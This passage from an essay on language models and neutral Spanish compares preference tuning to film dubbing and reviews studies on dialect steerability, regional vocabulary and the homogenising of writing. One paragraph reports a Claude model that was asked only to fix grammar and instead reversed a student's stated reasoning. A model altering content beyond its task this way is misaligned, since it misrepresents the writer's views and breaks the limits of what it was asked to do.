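A model that never uses a form by default may still be able to produce it. To test this, Kou and colleagues added an instruction to reply in the user's variety, which they named. They then compared each feature's frequency in the replies with its frequency in authentic writing. A score of 1 would mean the model used the features as often as real writers do.

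| Model after DPO | African American English, on request | By default | Singlish, on request | By default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2, 7 billion | 0.567 | 0.009 | 0.288 | 0.002 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.588 | 0.009 | 0.251 | 0.007 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.411 | 0.015 | 0.391 | 0.006 |

The default figures are close to zero, but an explicit request raises the African American features to roughly half their natural frequency, which means post-training has not erased them. Because the table covers only tuned models, it can't show whether the base models would have done better.

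How often a model uses a dialect's features is also a limited test of how well it can write that dialect. The average hides gaps. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, only three of the five main features reached half their authentic rate. A writer can also use the right features in the wrong places, or in a way that caricatures the dialect's speakers. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work by Eve Fleisig and others, who found more stereotyping in a model's replies when they asked it to imitate the user's dialect. The *Cloud Atlas* dubbers caricatured speakers in this way when they used the dub's one Castilian accent to make some young men sound obnoxious.

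### When the ability goes as well

These models could still use dialect when prompted, even though they had stopped using it by default. Dierking and colleagues show that a model can also lose the ability to depart from its default. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of steerability, in which it no longer produces another perspective even on request.

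Their value questions cover six cultural dimensions. For example, a question about whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open tests comfort with uncertainty. For each dimension, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each side. They then told the model to answer according to a stated principle, and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 on questions it hadn't seen in training. The untrained model starts at 50% in the first row because they trained half the copies towards each side.

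| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer that fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After SFT, the model almost always picked the trained answer, whatever the instructions were. A model that fails this way might still be able to identify which answer fits the requested principle but not give it, or it might have lost that ability.

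To separate them, Dierking and colleagues described one side to the model and asked which of the two answers expressed it. Recognition fell almost as far as steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. Only a small share of the steering failures looked like a refusal to follow an instruction the model could apply.

They then trained the collapsed models only to recognise which answer belonged to which side. This raised steerability to 95%, above its original level, even though the new examples never asked the model to adopt either view. Some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks, because the recognition questions use much the same wording as the steering instructions. The default mostly stayed where one-sided training had put it, but in one of the twelve runs the model afterwards chose the trained side by default on only 35% of questions.

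Recognition and steerability don't always rise and fall together. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, one-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. The untrained model had been poor at recognising the two groups' positions, so the training may have taught it something about them. Training on recognition still improved both measures, even though a loss of recognition can't explain the fall in steerability here.

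The strength of training matters more for steerability than for the default. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% when β was 2, which keeps a model close to its starting point, but both fell below 25% when β was 0.05. A developer can therefore give a model a firm default and keep most of its flexibility, but testing only the default answers wouldn't show whether that flexibility remained.

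The results also depend on the test's format. The figures near zero come from tests where the choice was between two printed options. When Llama 3.1 had to answer in its own words, a judge model scored how closely each answer followed the instruction, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When the instruction was to take the side opposite the trained one, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still argued for that side, but less fully. After recognition training the average rose to 6.63, although about 13% of the answers were too malformed to score.

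These percentages are not a reliable forecast for dialect, because a value affects what a person is told to do, such as whether to defer to a boss or argue back, while a dialect affects how the same advice sounds. A model could use either variety to give the theatre-goer the same advice about talking to her sister. The tests also differ, because Kou and colleagues had models write replies freely, the format in which the value-trained models lost least.

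The training differed even more. Dierking and colleagues made every example favour one side, and they propose controlling the resulting default with a method called stance-distribution matching. In the Olmo 2 preference data, fewer than one prompt in a hundred contained detectable dialect, and the chosen answer was seldom more standard than the rejected one. The model may have kept its ability to write African American English on request because almost nothing in the data trained it not to.

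## Which Spanish do language models write?

A writer of English can fill a page without using any regional forms. This is harder in Spanish, because a writer addressing one reader informally has to choose between forms such as *tienes* and *tenés*, and everyday words, such as the word for "computer", vary from country to country. Spanish is therefore a good language for testing whether an assistant's prose is typical of a particular region. So far, researchers have learned more about which regional forms models recognise than about which ones they write.

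### What models know about regional Spanish

In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025) gave nine chat models the same 30 multiple-choice questions for each of seven varieties of Spanish. In the prompt, they told the model where it was born and asked it to choose the option that sounded most natural. Twenty questions were about grammar and ten about vocabulary, such as the word for a drinking straw. The table shows how many answers were correct.

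| Variety | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 23 | 29 |
| Chile | 17 | 24 |
| Río de la Plata | 16 | 28 |
| Mainland Caribbean | 15 | 22 |
| Mexico and Central America | 15 | 21 |
| Andes | 14 | 21 |
| Antilles | 14 | 21 |

All nine models did best on the Spanish of Spain. GPT-4o did nearly as well on the variety spoken in the Río de la Plata region, which includes Buenos Aires, but three smaller models got only 10 of those questions right. Some questions had just two options, so a model could have gotten a fair number right by guessing.

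Even for Spain, the models seem to handle textbook Spanish better than everyday speech. Eight of the nine missed a question by choosing *esta agua* ("this water"), the form that grammars recommend, when the expected answer was *este agua*, which many Spaniards say.

The low score for Mexico and Central America is surprising, given how many people live there. The grouping may partly explain it, since it combines Mexico with *vos* countries such as Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The expected words for a bus were *colectivo* and *bus*, although many Mexicans say *camión*.

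Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, tested vocabulary on a much larger scale. The questions came from VARILEX, a database in which local linguists recorded the usual words for 934 things in each country. Ten models had to pick, from a list, every word that a person from a given country would normally use. The score for each answer was

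*J*adj = (*J* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *J* is the number of words the model's answer shares with the database's answer, divided by the number of different words in the two answers together. *E* is roughly the value of *J* that random picks would produce.

VARILEX lists six words for "car", and Argentines mainly use *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. If a model picks *auto* and *carro*, its list and the Argentine list share one of their four different words, so *J* is 0.25. Two words picked at random would score about the same, so the adjusted score is 0. Picking *auto* and *coche* would raise *J* to 0.67 and the adjusted score to 0.56.

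GPT-4o had the best overall score, at only 0.346. Nine of the ten models did best on Spain, where the average score was 0.380. Argentina had the next highest average, at 0.329. All ten did worst on Chile, where none scored above 0.152.

Kawasaki also asked 10,164 yes-or-no questions about single words, and eight of the ten models again did best on Spain. These results depend heavily on a model's tendency to answer yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes for only 1.5% of the words it should have accepted, perhaps because the questions were about what "you" usually say.

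### How much does the amount of text explain?

Companies don't disclose how much of their models' training text comes from each country, so both studies used CEREAL, a collection of Spanish web pages sorted by country, as a substitute. Just over half of its words come from Spain, where only about 9% of native Spanish speakers live.

Mayor-Rocher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a variety's average score and its share of CEREAL. But there are only seven varieties, and Spain is far ahead on both measures. The correlation is much weaker among the other six. For example, Mexico alone has more text than Chile, but Mexico and Central America scored lower.

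In Kawasaki's yes-or-no questions, a country's score generally depended more on its amount of text than on how much its vocabulary differed from Spain's. In the multiple-choice questions, the difference from Spain mattered more. Equatorial Guinea, for example, has the least text of the 21 countries and came last on average in the yes-or-no test. It came third in the multiple-choice test, where its vocabulary is among the closest to Spain's, so a model could do well by answering as if the questions were about Spain.

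Neither factor explains the result for Chile, which has the fourth-largest amount of text. Its vocabulary is far from Spain's, but Colombia's and Costa Rica's are even further by the same measure, and models did better on both countries. GPT-4o also missed only one of the ten vocabulary questions about Chile in the smaller study.

The Chilean entries in VARILEX may partly explain Chile's last place. In the multiple-choice test, the strongest and weakest models got almost the same score for Chile, and in the yes-or-no test GPT-4o did worse there than random guessing. A strong model rarely does that unless the answer key differs from the usage it learned. Kawasaki acknowledges that the database's labels may have contributed to the differences between countries. Until someone checks those labels with Chilean speakers, Chile's last place is weak evidence that models know Chilean Spanish worst.

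### What they write to an Argentine

Recognising a form is different from using it. A dubber in Mexico City has to know that *vos* is Argentine to keep it out of a script. Kawasaki's test covers only judgements about words, and there is much less evidence about what models write.

For *Interacción humanx-chatbot* (2025), the Buenos Aires linguists Salerno and Vilar held two conversations with GPT-4o and two with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They asked for informal instructions for making a kite, using the usual Argentine word, *barrilete*. They also asked for conjugated verbs, because Spanish instructions often use infinitives, which don't reveal whether the writer says *tú* or *vos*.

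When the request didn't mention a country, GPT-4o suggested decorating the kite with *pegatinas* ("stickers") and Gemini suggested making it from *hojas de periódico* ("sheets of newspaper"). The linguists considered both terms foreign to their own Spanish and pretended not to understand them. GPT-4o offered other names for stickers, then used whichever word the linguists used.

Gemini explained what a newspaper was as if to a child. When given the Argentine word, *diario*, it took this to mean a private diary. It later treated the difference between countries as one of status, describing *periódico* as the more general and formal word and *diario* as the more colloquial one.

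In the other two conversations, the linguists said the instructions were for an Argentine. Both chatbots then used *vos* in the instructions, so they could produce it. But GPT-4o introduced its list with *aquí tienes*, a *tú* form, although a model of the same name had correctly answered 28 of 30 questions about the Río de la Plata variety. It also wrote *salí a volar tu barrilete*, which copies the English "fly your kite". In most Spanish, a person makes a kite fly rather than "flying" it. Gemini began with the Argentine *Dale!* ("OK!") and said the kite would fly *re bien* ("really well"). Salerno and Vilar suggest that such phrases serve mainly to add local colour.

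Four conversations with models that have since been replaced can show that these things happen, but not how often. The opening requests contained no *vos* forms, so they didn't test whether a chatbot uses *vos* when the user does.

*Sesgos lingüísticos y estilo digital en las respuestas inteligentes de Gmail* (Von Stecher, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Between April and July 2025, Von Stecher had colleagues send 80 short work emails to a new Gmail account in Buenos Aires, and he collected the three replies that Gmail suggested for each. Twenty of the emails used *vos*, but none of the 240 suggested replies did. One email read *enviame por favor la última versión del texto* ("please send me the latest version of the text"), in which *enviame* is an Argentine verb form, and Gmail suggested *Aquí lo tienes* ("Here you have it").

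The suggestions did include some Argentine expressions, however. *Dale* appeared in 15 of them, always next to another expression of agreement, and the most common reply was *No hay drama!* ("No problem!"), which is popular in Argentina. The suggestions did not use the local pronoun *vos* or its verb forms. Neutral Spanish also avoids *vos*, but dubbers would probably have removed *dale* as well.

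Other suggestions resembled translated English. Von Stecher compares *Suena bien* ("Sounds good") and *Se ve bien* ("Looks good") to phrases that spread through dubbed American films, such as *olvídalo* ("forget it").

His result is consistent, but most of the suggestions were too short to need a pronoun. About 86% had two to four words, and he gives examples of *tú* forms without saying how many there were. He also tested only one city. A description of the system published in 2016 says it learned from real emails and filtered out replies that were too informal or contained mistakes. If Google still uses such a filter, engineers may have excluded *vos* without any preference tuning.

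Translation programs also give some evidence of default vocabulary. Bürki (2023), in *Retos frente a las tecnologías digitales del lenguaje*, entered about ten English sentences into three of them and recorded the first translation each gave.

| English | DeepL | Google Translate | Microsoft Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| pullover | *suéter* | *jersey* | *jersey* |
| car | *coche* | *coche* | *auto* |
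| matches | *cerillas* | *fósforos* | *fósforos* |
| computer | *ordenador* | *computadora* | *computadora* |

DeepL mostly chose words from Spain. Google combined Spain's *jersey* with *computadora*, the usual word in the Americas. None of the programs used Argentina's *manteca* for "butter" or *pileta* for "swimming pool". The mixture resembles Petrella's description of neutral Spanish as a juxtaposition of several norms, though nobody chose these words one by one.

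Bürki also cites experiments in which machine translation systems used common words even more often than the translations they were trained on. For example, they translated "picture" as *imagen* more often, while rarer alternatives tended to disappear. These systems had no preference tuning, so a narrower Spanish vocabulary doesn't by itself show that human raters caused it.

### Digital linguistic bias and the Academy's project

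*El Sesgo Lingüístico Digital (SLD) en la inteligencia artificial* (Muñoz-Basols, Palomares Marín and Moreno-Fernández, 2024) introduced the term "digital linguistic bias" for the mixed language that AI produces. The bias can operate between languages, as when English shapes the sentence about flying a kite, or within a language, as when a chatbot treats *periódico* as normal and *diario* as a local variant. These may need different remedies, because more text from Spain could make a model's Spanish less English but would probably also make it less Argentine.

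In 2019 the Royal Spanish Academy announced LEIA (*Lengua Española e Inteligencia Artificial*), its project on the Spanish of machines, with the support of Telefónica. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook also joined. According to Iglesias Sánchez (2025), in *Regulación del español en la inteligencia artificial*, the project aims to ensure that machines use Spanish well and to create AI tools that encourage people to use it correctly. The Academy says this will protect the unity that allows more than 585 million people to understand one another. The Spanish government has contributed 5 million euros.

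The best-known result so far is an agreement with Google, announced in December 2023. Google's search engine now shows the Academy's definitions first, and its Android keyboard uses the Academy's dictionary for corrections and predictions. In 2024 the Academy announced a further phase with online grammar checking and a collection of regional usage that speakers can contribute to.

Critics object that LEIA promotes a single standard while praising diversity. Bürki asks what it means for a machine to "speak well", and in which variety. Salerno and Vilar argue that the supposedly unmarked Spanish matches the educated speech of Spain. They also point out that the Academy doesn't define "correct Spanish". Iglesias Sánchez adds that Madrid runs the project and that Latin American varieties depend on volunteers to be included.

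The Academy's director, Santiago Muñoz Machado, has openly favored a standard. In a 2021 speech that Bürki quotes, he said he hoped to persuade technology companies to train their machines to follow the Academy's canon. Two years later he warned that uncontrolled machines could produce "digital dialects". But he also said that some automatic correctors rejected almost 10% of the words in the Academy's dictionary, most of them from the Americas. Adding the dictionary to a keyboard could therefore make it accept more regional words.

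Iglesias Sánchez also criticises the Academy's main modern corpus because more than 30% of its word forms come from Spain. That is over three times Spain's share of native speakers, but well below its share of CEREAL. If CEREAL resembles what companies train on, the Academy's corpus would give a model training text that is less centred on Spain than the open web is.

The critics make a good case about LEIA's aims, but there is little evidence about its effect on language models. None of the critics shows that a company trained an assistant on the Academy's norms. Gmail's suggestions don't follow all of those norms, since 15 of the 35 exclamations Von Stecher collected lacked the opening mark (¡) that the Academy prescribes.

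### Testing preference tuning in Spanish

None of these studies compares a base model with its tuned version. Kawasaki's list includes two Gemma models whose names lack the suffix that usually marks a tuned version, but it doesn't include their tuned versions. The studies therefore don't test how preference tuning affects Spanish, and the models' tendency to use Spain's forms could come from any stage of training.

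Researchers could find out by adapting the English study by Kou and colleagues. Tülu 3, one of the models in that study, would be a reasonable choice because it is built on a Llama model that handles Spanish. People from Buenos Aires, Mexico City, Madrid and Santiago would write the same few hundred requests in their own words. Another version of each request would avoid regional forms as far as possible, to show which Spanish the model writes by default. Every copy of the model would answer each request several times, using the same chat template.

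The researchers would then count *tú* and *vos* verbs, along with infinitives and *usted* forms, which let a reply avoid the choice. VARILEX could supply the vocabulary, once someone had checked the Chilean entries. Several results are possible:

- If *tenés* became rarer after DPO even in replies to Argentines, and widely shared words replaced local ones, tuning would be doing something close to what dubbers do.
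- If *ordenador* and *vosotros* became more common everywhere, tuning would be moving the model towards Spain, which isn't neutralisation.
- If the base model hardly ever used *vos* with Argentines, tuning would have had little to remove, as with the constructed African American English requests.

Such counts would show when a form disappears but not why. To test the cause, researchers could repeat the DPO stage from the same SFT copy with the same pairs of answers, changing only the judges. One group would come from Mexico, another from Argentina and a third from many countries. In a further run, they could train the model to imitate the winning answers without showing it the losing ones. If *vos* declined just as much in that run, the wording of the answers would be enough to explain the decline without the comparisons.

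A simpler test requires no training. Researchers could take answers written by Argentines, change only the verbs from *vos* forms to *tú* forms, and have existing reward models score both versions. If the *tú* version scored higher even when the user had written *vos*, RLHF with those reward models would push an assistant away from the user's own Spanish.

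## Who gains from a neutral variety, and who bears the cost?

Most people lose little each time they meet a neutral variety. An Argentine who asks an assistant about a burst tyre can still change it if the answer says *tienes* instead of *tenés*. Many people also gain something, because one version costs less than several and reaches more places. The burden is heavier for people who have to produce the variety themselves, such as actors and writers, and for speakers who seldom hear their own accent except as a joke.

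### Who profits from a single dub

The company that pays for a translation saves the most. Iparraguirre, in *Hacia una definición del español neutro*, quotes the translator Castro Roig, who pointed out in 1996 that a single Spanish version also makes manuals, advertising and training courses cheaper. Viewers in small markets probably gain too, because a distributor might never pay for a Paraguayan dub of *Cinderella*, and subtitles don't help children who can't read yet.

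Mexican viewers do better than others because they hear foreign films in something close to the speech of their own capital. Martínez Moreno also cites a 2019 estimate by the Mexican dubbing companies' trade association that its industry did 70% of the region's dubbing. The association has reasons to prefer a large number, but the estimate fits Gutiérrez Maté's observation that most of the actors are Mexican.

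The neutral variety has put actors from outside central Mexico at a disadvantage. According to Martínez Moreno, they had to imitate that region's accent, and those who wanted a career in dubbing had to move there. He doesn't say how many did. Accent training has become a small business, and *Español neutro and marketing in Latin American and U.S. audiovisual media* (2021) draws on coaching videos that teach performers to neutralise a local accent.

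Martínez Moreno thinks Mexican actors hardly had to change their speech. But the Mexican comedian Eugenio Derbez complained at a 2016 press conference that dubbing actors constantly hear the objection "No, because it sounds very Mexican". He added that everyone in Latin America understands the Argentine *che* and the Venezuelan *chévere*. If he is right, some of what actors have to suppress would not confuse anyone.

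Ávalos (2019), in *Doblaje al español latino*, describes how an accent that the neutral variety excludes can become a comic curiosity. In the Latin American dub of Disney's *Bolt* (2008), the characters generally speak neutral Spanish, but members of the Argentine comedy group Les Luthiers voice some New York pigeons with *vos* and Buenos Aires slang.

Derbez was promoting *The Secret Life of Pets* (2016), which gave the same accent to one of its leads, a dog called Duke, and cast celebrities from five countries. Even Duke's Spanish is a compromise. He says *vos me entendés* ("you understand me") but also *te toca a ti* ("it's your turn"), where an Argentine would say *a vos*, and he avoids local slang. Ávalos argues that Universal displayed Latin American diversity to attract a large market. That seems likely, though the film's success doesn't show that the accents increased ticket sales.

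Some losses are avoidable even in a single version. The translator Julia Benseñor, whom Iparraguirre cites, argued in 1993 that literary translators should neutralise only regional marks and keep those of class, period and personality, because otherwise the characters become monotonous. By that standard, the slang and broken grammar that disappeared from *Cloud Atlas* could have been kept.

### Was neutrality imposed?

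Martínez Moreno bases his argument on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who denied that neutral words exist. If Bourdieu is right, a variety is neutral only because somebody made it so, and the history of neutral Spanish is about who had the power to do that.

The argument relies on several of Bourdieu's concepts. A *habitus* is a set of lasting habits, including ways of speaking, that feel natural to the people who have them. Capital can be money, skill or connections, and it becomes symbolic capital when other people recognise it as legitimate. People with enough symbolic capital can exercise symbolic power, which means they can make one view of the world seem like the way things are. This power works only while people don't notice that the view is arbitrary.

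Martínez Moreno applies these ideas to the competition for dubbing contracts after the Second World War. Whoever could present their own Spanish as neutral would dominate the market. Mexican companies used the money and skills of their country's film industry to get their Spanish recognized as neutral, and the speech habits of central Mexico became the norm for a continent. He calls this a violent imposition because viewers had no part in creating the variety they had to listen to.

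The economic history supports much of this, but the theory fits less well. Bourdieu held that symbolic power reflects domination in other areas of life, and Martínez Moreno concedes that Mexico influenced Latin America without dominating it. He offers the Mexican companies' connections only as a hypothesis. He also describes viewers as passive, yet writes elsewhere that consumers and film producers set the standards for dubbing while actors and directors have little say. The public's rejection of the early mixed-accent dubs suggests that viewers had a kind of veto, though nobody asked them which accent they wanted instead.

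Defenders of neutral Spanish can reply that audiences across Latin America largely accept it. Martínez Moreno agrees but counts this as evidence for his own view, since symbolic power is supposed to produce acceptance. Viewers would also accept neutral Spanish if they liked it or didn't care. We can't tell from acceptance alone which explanation is right as long as most films come with only one Latin American dub. Disney's four-version experiment could have helped, but no audience figures from it are available.

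Surveys of attitudes are scarce. In Llorente Pinto's study, *Sentimientos y sensaciones ante el español de las telenovelas hispanoamericanas*, 41 students at the University of Salamanca watched 10 to 12 minutes each of a Colombian telenovela, a Venezuelan one, and *Terranostra*, the Brazilian serial in neutral Spanish. The table shows how many of the 34 Spanish students made each comment about pronunciation and intonation.

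| Comment | Colombian | Venezuelan | Neutral dub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | 15 | 3 | 17 |
| Elegant | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Funny | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Artificial, not spontaneous | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Similar to my own | 5 | 2 | 15 |

Positive comments on the neutral dub outnumbered negative ones by 64 to 14, compared with 53 to 27 for the Venezuelan serial. The seven foreign students preferred the neutral dub even more clearly, perhaps because it resembled the Spanish they had learned in class.

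Both sides can find some support in the survey. The students liked the neutral dub, but they also ranked the accents, finding the neutral one correct and the two real ones funny. Some Andalusian students told Llorente Pinto that they wouldn't accept their own accent on the national news because the northern one sounds more serious. Bourdieu would have recognised their readiness to rank their own speech lower.

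The survey is weak evidence about dubbing, though. *Terranostra* takes place in the late nineteenth century and the other two serials in the present, so its formality may come from the period. The students also lived in Spain, outside the market that neutral Spanish mainly serves. A similar survey in Lima or Buenos Aires would be far more useful, but none seems to exist. Comments on internet forums are a poor substitute, because people with strong opinions are more likely to post and nobody knows how well they represent other viewers.

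### Who gains from a model's default

A developer that maintains one default style has less to test and correct than one that maintains twenty. Users who want predictable answers also benefit, as does anyone who needs a letter that readers in several countries will accept. People who already write much as the model does don't have to adapt, like an actor from Mexico City working on a neutral dub. Others have to accept wording that isn't theirs or spend time changing it.

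This matters most when people use a model to write in their own name. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 38 writers produced 300 short opinion essays. Each writer worked without a model, with the base model GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

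On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the main points of two essays on the same topic was 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the rise with InstructGPT was statistically significant. It came from the model's contributions, since the parts people wrote themselves were no more alike than when they wrote alone.

The effect is small and both models are long out of date, but few later experiments on people's writing include a base model. The result fits the idea that tuning narrows a model's suggestions. It doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because InstructGPT was also trained on example answers.

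In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked whose style writers converge on when they use AI suggestions. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and then write an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

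With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program that guessed the writer's country from the text was right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The emails were requests for leave, which don't need to mention local dishes, so missing references to Indian foods and festivals don't fully explain the convergence.

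To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted essays from each country with unaided essays from the other. Indian writers moved towards the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writers moved towards the Indians' by 0.12. Both groups apparently moved towards the model, whose style was closer to American writing. The evidence for a specifically Western shift is the difference between these two small effects.

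The changes in content were easier to see in how writers described a festival than in which one they chose. The model always suggested Christmas first, but Indian writers chose it about as often with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). One essay about Diwali written without suggestions mentioned the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and the worship of cows, while one written with suggestions mentioned lights and sweets and called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

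Indians finished their tasks 35% faster with the suggestions and Americans 30% faster, which is not a reliable difference. Indians, however, accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19% for Americans, and ended up with more of the model's wording in their essays. They also had to change at least one suggestion in slightly more of their tasks. Americans gained more efficiency, as the abstract reports, only when the gain is measured per suggestion.

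*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a later paper, finds changes in what people argue as well as in how they write. In its experiment, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who let the model write much of the essay, nearly 70% more essays took neither side. These writers also reported more often that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. Access to the model was random, but participants decided how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

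In another part of the study, the researchers had models revise essays from 2021. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so America was perhaps not ready for them. A Claude model that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion. Neutral Spanish can make a character blander, but it isn't supposed to change what the character thinks.

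There is some evidence from Spanish too. *Identidad lingüística en declive* (Contreras, 2026) compared about 64 texts that students at the University of Pamplona, in Colombia, wrote with and without AI. Students writing without AI about a vallenato music festival used local words such as *parranda* (a party) and *piquería* (a contest of improvised verse), and compared the festival with Tomorrowland, the Belgian dance music festival. The AI versions used *festividad*, *evento* and *actividades*. In texts about Medellín's flower fair, the AI versions used *los locales* instead of *paisas*, the name for people from the region.

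These replacements look very much like the ones a dubber would make. But Contreras gives examples instead of counts, so the comparison shows that regional words can disappear this way, not how often they do. Some local terms, such as *acordeonero* ("accordion player"), also appear in the AI versions. The students wrote their unaided texts on paper and the AI versions digitally, which may have affected their style.

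Writers may accept such losses because each of them gains something. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews two experiments that show this pattern. Doshi and Hauser found that a model's ideas made individual stories better but more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model felt more productive while their ideas converged. Each writer has little reason to give up the better story, so readers bear the loss of variety.

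A writer can also lose a recognisable voice. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes measuring this with the "Idiolect Erasure Rate". Researchers train a program to identify authors from their messages, then test it on the same people's messages after an assistant has rewritten them. The rate is the drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 50% would give a rate of 30 percentage points. The result depends on the program, the messages and the rewriting instructions, so researchers can't use it to rank assistants in general. A high rate isn't always harmful, since it could help a whistleblower stay anonymous.

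### Four differences between a studio and a developer

| | Dubbing | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Distributors, studios and dubbing directors | Developers, through their choice of data, judges and training settings |
| Is the rule written down? | Partly, in company guidelines and an Argentine decree | Partly, in general guidance on tone and values |
| Can the audience choose another version? | Seldom in cinemas, more often on streaming services | Usually in a chat, less easily in autocomplete |
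| Does the output change the audience's own language? | Some people say so, but measurements are lacking | Studies have measured it for some English words |

Someone who dislikes a dub can find out which studio made it, and the director can explain or defend the choice of a word. When a form is missing from a model's answers, it may be that no one decided to leave it out, because training can amplify a slight majority among thousands of judgements.

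A written rule, even a bad one, is much easier to challenge than a developer's general request for a warm or helpful tone. Lila Petrella, whom Iparraguirre cites, pointed out that Argentina's legislators had drafted their dubbing law without consulting linguists. Other institutions can also write a competing rule. Kornfeld (2019) studied the style manuals that the Argentine public television channels Encuentro and Pakapaka used between 2012 and 2015, which set out a "neutral Argentinian" as an alternative to a single Spanish for everyone. The channels kept the idea of a neutral default but based it on Argentine Spanish.

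Chat users have more choice than cinema audiences because they can ask for another variety. This worked to some extent when Kou and colleagues tried it with African American English. But users have to know they can ask, and those who already write in the default variety never need to ask. Agarwal and colleagues point out that autocomplete tools don't let writers give the model instructions.

Developers could adapt the suggestions to each writer's style. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), doing so raised the share of AI text that people used by about five percentage points and made them feel more strongly that the text was theirs. In that experiment at least, users could have a useful assistant and keep their own voice.

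### Does the output come back as speech?

Martínez Moreno claims that neutral Spanish changes what people like to watch but not how they talk, because nobody uses it in conversation. This doesn't follow, since viewers can pick up a phrase from a film without adopting the whole variety. He also contradicts himself near the end of the article by writing that neutral Spanish transformed how people understand and use the language. Llorente Pinto reports that Mexican expressions are entering the speech of many Latin American countries and that this worries some professionals there. Neither measured such a change, and Mexican telenovelas and music could have caused it as easily as dubbing.

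For language models, the best evidence comes from Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. They searched more than 700,000 hours of unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

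In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more frequent. "Delve" then fell to 15% below the estimate, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. Speakers may have dropped "delve" once it became a well-known sign of AI writing, or they may have seen it less often because newer models use it less.

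Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. People may borrow words from a human partner in much the same way, but a chatbot can talk to hundreds of millions of people.

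Three minutes is too short to show a lasting change in language, and the podcasts can't show whether the same speakers changed their habits permanently. The spread of "delve" is also weak evidence about regional speech, because it added a marked form to people's English rather than removing one. Padmakumar and He also raise the possibility that future models will learn from the more uniform text people write with today's models, which would narrow their suggestions again. Nobody has yet followed Argentines who write with an assistant every day to see whether they start saying *tienes*.

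## Can training objectives preserve what neutralisation removes?

Several research groups have tried to keep models from losing variety by changing the training objective or the preference data. Their methods protect different things, and the difference can affect whether a user gets a suitable answer. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests dishes with animal products by default but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. If a developer instead made the recipes more diverse, so that one in twenty was vegan, a user who had explained her diet would still have a 95% chance of getting a dish she couldn't eat.

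### Three goods called diversity

"Diversity" can mean that a model gives different answers when someone repeats a prompt, which helps a novelist looking for ideas. It can also mean that the model's answers still sometimes include minority views, or that a reply fits what a particular user needs and how she writes, whatever answers other users get.

An assistant could produce varied Spanish and represent every country proportionally, yet still answer most users in another country's Spanish most of the time. Suppose it picked a national variety at random for each answer, in proportion to the number of speakers. A Mexican would get Mexican Spanish only about a quarter of the time, and a Spaniard would get the Spanish of Spain about one time in eleven. The variety would also change from one reply to the next, rather like the mixed accents that audiences rejected in *Pinocchio*.

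An assistant that answered Argentines in Argentine Spanish and Mexicans in Mexican Spanish would suit them much better than one that used neutral Spanish. But it might also give one Argentine the same answer sixteen times, and the diversity measures Karouzos and colleagues applied to Olmo 3 would record that as a collapse.

Viewpoints need separate treatment too. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that answered in those proportions would represent the population over thousands of conversations, but someone who asked once would read only one proposal. An answer that described all four would inform that person better, and the model could give the same answer every time.

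### Rewarding rare answers

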